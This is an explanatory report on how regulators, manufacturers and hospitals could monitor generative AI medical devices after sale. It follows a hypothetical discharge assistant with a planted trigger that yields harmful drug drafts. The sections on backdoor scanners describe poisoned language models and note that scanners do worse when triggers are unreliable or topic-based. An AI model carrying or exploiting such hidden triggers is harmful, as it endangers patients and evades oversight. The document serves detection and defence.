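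Testers can also run prepared cases on a schedule. A fixed set is good for checking that an old fault hasn't returned, but poor at finding a new one. A set of 1,000 ordinary cases has about a 10% chance of containing the trigger, and rerunning it every week doesn't improve those odds. With 1,000 new cases each week, the chance rises to over 99% within a year. Pharmacists wouldn't have to label all 52,000 cases if a computer first compared the outputs with those of an earlier version or another model.

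A hospital that uses the same language model for several jobs can also look for problems that appear in more than one of them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends monitoring the operations that different tools share. Its example is a rare word fragment that triggers biased language when it appears many times in one patient's notes. If the discharge assistant's model also wrote referral letters and visit notes for the same patients, the trigger could appear several times as often.

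### Scans for planted triggers

A scan examines the model itself, so it can find a trigger before any patient encounters it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for traces that planted triggers tend to leave and ranks the likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests where the trigger produced a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%), with no false alarms among 13 clean models.

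Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. If a regulator scanned 1,000 clinical models and one had a planted trigger, the scanner would probably find it but might also flag 200 clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a different scan that initially flagged two of six clean models because of how their developers had trained them. An adjustment removed both false alarms. Detecting that a model had a trigger was easier than identifying the trigger, but a hospital might not need to know what the trigger is to stop using the model.

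Scanners can also do worse when a trigger is less reliable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions for detectors. Four detectors scored perfectly on language models whose triggers worked nearly every time. On models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and in the worst case were close to guessing. In an earlier competition, less reliable triggers made little difference. The discharge assistant's trigger works 80% of the time, so it would count as less reliable.

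Triggers that are topics instead of fixed phrases may also be harder to find. One assumption behind Microsoft's scanner is that a model's own text will reveal its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model triggered by a topic, and only 1 of 512 text samples was related to the topic. A drug combination that doctors can write in many ways could be similarly hard to find.

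Hospitals often lack the access that a scan requires. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who uses a model over the internet can't scan it. Microsoft also hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) presents a tool for healthcare images, but the tool needs the training data, and its medical test used chest X-rays of only 28 by 28 pixels.

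Scans may also find some accidental triggers. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Some detection methods could help find and fix these, although the programme's main tests used planted triggers.

### Replaying one incident

Replay puts no patient at risk, so an investigator can vary an incident until its cause is clear. Suppose a pharmacist strikes out a harmful draft and reports it. With a complete record of the case, an investigator could proceed as follows:

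1. Run the original input ten times to rule out a random error.
2. Remove each of the patient's 11 drugs in turn and run each version five times. The harmful drafts should stop only when one of the two dangerous drugs is missing. If both are still present, the chance that all five drafts are safe is 0.03% (0.2⁵).
3. Add the pair to ten other patients' cases. If most of those drafts are harmful too, the pair is the trigger.

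This takes 75 runs, which a pharmacist could read in an afternoon. If no drug made a difference, the investigator would go on to the diagnoses, lab results and sentences in the notes.

Once the trigger is known, the investigator can also use the logs to list the 100 or so patients a year whose drafts contained the drug pair, including the 40 whose harmful drafts nobody caught. Clinicians can then contact anyone still taking both drugs.

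A single report can therefore be enough. If clinicians report two triggered failures a year from corrected drafts, as estimated earlier, the first report would arrive after about six months on average, compared with five years if reports came only from injuries. At the same reporting rate, clinicians would also report about 125 ordinary errors a year, but rerunning every reported case ten times would take fewer than 1,300 runs a year.

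To make replay possible, the hospital or manufacturer has to keep the details that adverse-event reports often lack, plus any documents the software retrieved:

| What to keep | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Input | A summary of the notes may leave out the trigger |
| Version | A later version may not fail in the same way |
| Settings | Local instructions or the degree of randomness may affect the output |
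| Retrieved documents | The trigger may be in a drug guide or old note that the software looked up |
| Output | The investigator has to know which failure to reproduce |

Storage is unlikely to be a problem. At 100 kilobytes a draft, a year of the assistant's records would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Randomness is a bigger problem. Ten runs are plenty to reproduce a failure that happens 80% of the time, but one that happens 2% of the time takes about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. If an AI judge grades the results, its verdicts can vary too. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time.

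Privacy creates another difficulty, because a complete input is part of a patient's medical record. Wang and colleagues removed names, ages, sexes and dates from radiology reports before giving them to a language model. Removing these details protects patients but could also remove the trigger. If a failure occurs only in patients over 85, it may not recur when the case is replayed without the patient's age. Replaying the complete input inside the hospital's own systems would avoid this problem.

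Vendors can also change a model without changing the product's name. If the model has changed since the incident, a normal result on replay could mean that the original error was random or that the update removed the fault. Vendors would need to keep old versions available so that investigators could find out which. A hospital that runs the same test cases every day could at least tell roughly when the model changed.

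### Pooling logs across hospitals

A single hospital sees the dangerous pair about once every two years, so it is unlikely to find the trigger by comparing its own cases. The table assumes that clinicians correct half of the harmful drafts and that the logs separate these corrections from edits for style. Four corrected drafts with the same pair are enough to meet the strict rule described earlier.

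| Hospitals that pool logs | Triggered failures corrected a year | Average wait for the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 years |
| 10 | 2 | 2 years |
| 200 | 40 | 5 weeks |

If the logs mix corrections with edits for style, even all 200 hospitals together may need most of a year to find the trigger. It also matters which hospitals take part. If only ten transplant centres prescribe the dangerous pair of drugs, monitoring those ten could find the trigger as quickly as monitoring the whole network, but monitoring only the other hospitals would miss it.

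*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by researchers at Google, calls for proactive monitoring because complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough. It also warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations. Privacy law contributes to this limit. Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European rules can restrict the comparisons between patients and hospitals that would reveal a poisoned model.

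Hospitals could share counts instead of records, much as insurers do in the FDA's Sentinel system for drugs. Each hospital would run the same program on its own logs. For each software version and drug pair, it would report how many drafts the assistant wrote and how many of those drafts clinicians corrected. Very small counts might still identify someone, since a small hospital may have only one patient taking a rare pair. A trusted centre could combine the counts before anyone else sees them, then ask the hospitals involved to replay their cases.

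Pooling helps only if the trigger recurs. An attacker might use a planted trigger just once, against one patient. Investigators would then have to find it by scanning the model or replaying that one case.

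## Who must monitor, and how far do regulators rely on it?

The FDA's device centre is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device "through greater reliance on postmarket monitoring". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes this passage from the agency's August 2026 discussion paper.

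### Is it a good trade?

For a rare trigger, the FDA would lose little by accepting a smaller premarket test. A test of 5,000 drafts has only a 33% chance of containing one of the discharge assistant's triggered failures, and the tester would probably mistake the failure for an ordinary error.

The trade is much riskier for common faults. Suppose the assistant's background error rate were really 1% instead of 0.5%. A test of about 1,600 drafts would probably reveal this before the product reached any patients. In use, the assistant writes about 83,000 drafts a month, so each month the fault went unnoticed would add more than 400 bad drafts.

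Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, supports trading lighter premarket testing for postmarket monitoring. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. It also argues that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, and that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. That last claim is doubtful, because only 9% of the AI healthcare tools in the review described earlier had a surveillance plan. If manufacturers did monitor anyway, the FDA would gain little by offering lighter testing in return.

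Existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. In her firm's experience, the device centre has been reluctant to use this option. The agency's record on monitoring is also a reason for caution, because its surveillance network for devices had published no results by July 2026.

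A discussion paper doesn't change any of this by itself. The FDA has left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes, and Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

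There are also few products to apply the trade to yet. The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. (Innolitics counts one, cleared in December 2025, though it describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.)

### Would the suggested monitoring find a trigger?

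Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of monitoring from the discussion paper. The manufacturer could periodically repeat its benchmark tests and compare the scores with preset thresholds. Clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The manufacturer could also watch for declining performance as patients, data or parts of the model change.

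The table estimates what these methods would cost for the discharge assistant if a pharmacist takes five minutes to read a draft and costs $100 an hour (another invented number). The last row is for an AI judge, which the FDA calls a machine-based supervisory agent. That row assumes the judge performs as well as the model that screened Chinese radiology reports, and that the error is visible in the text.

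| Method | Drafts pharmacists read | Cost of their time | Chance of including a triggered failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 1,000 ordinary cases | 1,000 | $8,300 | 8% |
| Review of 100 drafts a month for a year | 1,200 | $10,000 | 9% |
| Review of 1,000 drafts a month for a year | 12,000 | $100,000 | 62% |
| AI judge that flags 1% of a year's drafts | 10,000 | $83,000 | Nearly 100% |

Watching for a decline in average accuracy is by far the worst value, because it would require 4.8 million labelled drafts, which would cost $40 million.

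Repeating the benchmark doesn't improve its 8% chance. If the pass mark were 99%, the assistant would pass with or without the trigger. A manufacturer could learn more from the same test by comparing each answer with the previous version's as well as checking the total score.

The choice of benchmark cases matters more than how often the manufacturer repeats them. According to Innolitics, the FDA's suggested topics include drug interactions, doses for patients with poor kidney function, reworded questions and attempts to manipulate the system. All are plausible places to look for triggers, but reading the answers from the test of every drug pair described earlier would cost at least $150,000.

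Innolitics has proposed a more ambitious version to the FDA. One model would generate test cases suited to each hospital, another would determine the correct answers, and a computer would compare these with the device's answers every night. With 1,000 new cases a night that matched real use, the first triggered failure would appear after about 12 days on average. But a model that generates typical patients might never combine two drugs that only transplant centres prescribe together. The nightly test would also find about five ordinary errors a night, so the manufacturer would have to search the errors for repeated drug pairs as well as track the score.

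The AI judge's good value in the table depends heavily on how well the judge is assumed to perform. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA recognises that someone would have to evaluate the supervisory tools too. The agency's suggested principles for premarket tests would require whoever grades the answers to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model. The same rule would make sense after sale, since a judge built on the assistant's own model could fail on the same trigger.

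Whatever the method, someone would still have to rerun the bad drafts to tell a triggered failure from an ordinary error.

### Keeping track of changes

Many generative AI products run on another company's model. That company may update the model, and the update could create a trigger even if the device's manufacturer changes nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

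The agency also suggests that model developers could file confidential information for its reviewers to consult. According to Hall Render, a file could describe a model's known failures, its performance in subgroups, the developer's commitments about updates and whether audit logs are available. This would help an investigator who needs to rerun a case on the version that produced it. However, filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose much.

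Manufacturers can already use a predetermined change control plan to agree on some future changes with the FDA, so that they don't have to make a new submission for each one. In the FDA's old review of software recalls, most of the defects came from changes made after release, so the tests attached to such a plan deserve close attention. If they measure only average accuracy, an update that creates a trigger will pass.

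### Manufacturers or hospitals?

MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring under the discussion paper, although clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role. The FDA is asking how to divide the work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Hospitals want vendors to do the monitoring. The FDA asked for advice on real-world monitoring in September 2025 and received more than 100 comments. In the *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main lobbying group, argued that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of what they sell. It pointed out that hospitals often can't see how a model works, and that small and rural ones may not have the staff to monitor it. The American College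 of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups repeated the demand in 2026.

Hospitals have an interest in this answer, but the arithmetic supports it. No single hospital could complete the 12,000-draft review in a year, because each has only 5,000 drafts a year. Split across all 200 hospitals, the review comes to 60 drafts and five hours of a pharmacist's time at each. Someone has to combine the results, and the manufacturer is the only party that already deals with every hospital.

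The manufacturer needs help from hospitals, because hospitals know which drafts their pharmacists corrected and which patients came back ill. Without this information, the manufacturer will have a million drafts and few clues about which are wrong. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience they don't always do so. A contract could require the manufacturer to keep versions and investigate failures, and the hospital to pass on corrections.

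Device companies mostly opposed new duties. According to MedTech Dive, AdvaMed, their largest US lobbying group, argued in 2025 that existing quality rules already provide robust ways to monitor devices, and warned against duplicating them. Those rules could work for the discharge assistant if clinicians complained about a few of the drafts they corrected and the company reran every case. At the reporting rate used earlier, the first complaint about a triggered failure would arrive after about six months. But if the company recorded each complaint as an isolated error within the expected 0.5%, it could follow its own procedures for years without finding the trigger.

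The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which don't change on their own after release, may not need postmarket monitoring. That reasoning works for faults that develop as a model learns, but a locked model can already contain a trigger when it is released, or acquire one when something around it changes, as the alert for smokers did.

Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, wanted patients to know when AI has influenced their care and when a model has been updated. Telling them would cost much less than reviewing thousands of drafts, and it would help with attribution, one of the weakest steps in reporting. If telling patients that software drafted their orders raised the chance of attribution from 20% to 40%, reports of triggered failures would double, though only from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective,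 a patient-rights group, wanted monitoring to count extra visits, delays and confusion as well as injuries. This would produce more reports, although many would be unrelated to AI.

The American Hospital Association also suggested adding fields to adverse-event reports for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and its real patients. These might help with drift, but the software version and the complete input would be more useful for finding a trigger.

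### Which products should get the most attention?

Nearly everyone who commented wanted monitoring to depend on risk, but they disagreed about how to judge risk. The FDA's draft framework scores a product on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The discharge assistant would probably count as one that acts under a clinician's supervision, which the FDA places below fully autonomous software.

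In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to consider who checks an output before it affects a patient, and to avoid sharp jumps in requirements between categories. Both requests are reasonable, but supervision deserves credit only if it works. Marcus Schabacker, head of the safety nonprofit ECRI, made this point in November 2026 with the example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray after an AI system has read it. The hospital can't tell how many serious errors this check catches just from knowing that it takes place, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In the running example, the check misses half of the serious errors.

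In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, Coleman (2025) argues that premarket validation is necessary but not sufficient for AI whose unpredictable behaviour appears late or irregularly, as a failure with a rare trigger would. The proposal would require extra surveillance only for products that have unpredictable outputs and pose a medium or high risk to patients. These products would undergo either periodic revalidation or performance monitoring, and other devices would rely on existing safety processes.

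Targeted monitoring would save money, and the discharge assistant would probably qualify for it. The failures it could detect would depend on the method. Revalidation on a fixed set of cases would have the same weakness as the benchmark in the table, and performance monitoring would have to measure more than average performance.

The harder problem is deciding which products are unpredictable before the trigger is known. Most people would have called the heart-drug alert predictable because it was simple rule-based software, yet timolol eye drops stopped it from firing. A cheap compromise would be to require every product to keep enough information to rerun a case, and to reserve expensive review for the products that seem most dangerous.

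The 2026 discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so the FDA is unlikely to please everyone.

### ECRI's contract and the TEMPO pilot

The FDA has started to pay for some monitoring research. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help it develop a framework for measuring the devices' performance over time where clinicians use them. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

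The project complements ECRI's problem-reporting network, which relies on someone noticing an incident. The project's ability to find a rare trigger will depend on which hospitals join and what they record. Ten average hospitals would together have about four of the assistant's triggered failures a year, but ten that never prescribe the dangerous pair would have none. A framework that collected only accuracy scores would probably miss those four failures. Investigators would have records to search if the framework kept the inputs, outputs and corrections.

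Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who can take a device offline. This matters for triggered failures because early evidence will often be limited. A pharmacist with two suspicious drafts and a successful rerun needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to stop the assistant from writing orders for patients on those two drugs.

Another FDA programme, the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, comes closer to the trade in the discussion paper. It lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements. According to MedTech Dive, the pilot includes products that use generative AI. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

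TEMPO should produce evidence about whether such products help patients on average. It is less suited to finding rare failures, unless the pilot is very large or the companies examine individual cases. If a failure were as rare as the discharge assistant's, a pilot of 1,000 uses would have an 8% chance of including at least one, and a pilot of 10,000 a 55% chance. In a therapy call, the trigger might be an unusual way of mentioning suicide, and a patient who was badly advised might stop calling. Recordings or transcripts would therefore be more useful than outcome scores for finding such a failure. In 2024, FDA advisers suggested that companies regularly review chat transcripts and that errors be collected in a central database, RAPS reported.

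### What can regulators already require?

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA a stronger tool than pilots or research contracts. The agency can order a manufacturer to study certain moderate- and high-risk devices after they go on sale, including devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and must start the surveillance within 15 months of the order. In most cases, the FDA can require up to three years of surveillance without the manufacturer's agreement.

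A Section 522 order has to specify a question, so it is better for measuring a suspected trigger than for finding an unknown one. It is also slow, since the assistant would produce 100 triggered failures in 15 months, while a pharmacist who suspected a particular drug pair could have tested it on the first afternoon. Section 522 has no general requirement for logs, version records or subgroup results, but the FDA could insist on them when it approves a study plan.

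The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Other articles require the systems to record events automatically, and providers and users such as hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The technical documentation must identify the system's version and state its accuracy for particular groups of people.

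These rules would give an investigator much more to work with than a typical adverse-event report, but the Act doesn't require a medical log to contain the complete input. Six months is also a short time to keep logs of a rare failure. A single hospital waits five years on average for its second triggered failure, and by then it may have deleted the log of the first. A manufacturer with logs from all 200 hospitals would have plenty to study, with about 40 triggered failures in any six months.

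Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, they must report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article, because Europe's device regulations already require manufacturers to report harm to health. Either way, someone must first connect the harm with the software.

The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until 2 August 2028. On either timetable, the duties did not yet bind device manufacturers in December 2026.

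Great Britain has had new surveillance rules for medical devices since 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must run a surveillance system in proportion to a device's risk and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. They must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents. The assistant's trigger would be unlikely to cause a significant increase, because 80 extra errors a year only slightly exceeds the usual chance variation of 71. The rules cover all kinds of medical devices and don't specifically require a log of each AI input and output, a record of the version that produced it, or accuracy results for subgroups.

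British regulators discussed frameworks for generative AI with their US counterparts at an industry conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Clinical AI outside device law

All these powers apply only if a product is legally a medical device or, in the EU, a high-risk AI system. In the United States, much clinical AI isn't a device. Congress excluded some software that supports a clinician's decisions, if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Tools for documentation, care coordination and contacting patients may also fall outside the FDA's authority, according to Hall Render.

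The discussion paper doesn't settle where FDA oversight ends. According to Covington, the agency accepts that some or all of the generative AI tools now spreading through healthcare may fall outside its oversight, but doesn't identify which ones. Meanwhile, companies have a reason to stay unregulated. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on medical devices, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

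The American Hospital Association wants monitoring standards to exclude decision-support and administrative tools. It argues that extra requirements are impractical because hospitals often build decision support for a particular problem and may use it for only about six months. That concern is fair for small local projects, but the alerts that failed because of eye drops and a nasal spray were also decision support, and they are among the clearest real examples of triggered failures. If the discharge assistant qualified for the exclusion, nobody would have a duty under device law to look for the 40 triggered failures it would have in six months.

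Hospitals can still monitor these tools themselves, and clinicians can report problems to ECRI. Federal certification of health-record software has also provided some oversight. The US health department proposed a rule that would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support, according to ECRI's *AI Resources*.

Consumer products have even less supervision. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that gives users personalised wellness advice, and said the feature didn't need a premarket submission. ECRI warned Congress that wellness devices that estimate measurements such as blood oxygen aren't subject to mandatory reporting, HIT Consultant reported.

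General chatbots are also currently outside the FDA's purview, though many people use them for medical advice. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Independent researchers discovered the failure of ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner in a test they chose to run. Device law doesn't require OpenAI to repeat that test when it updates the product.
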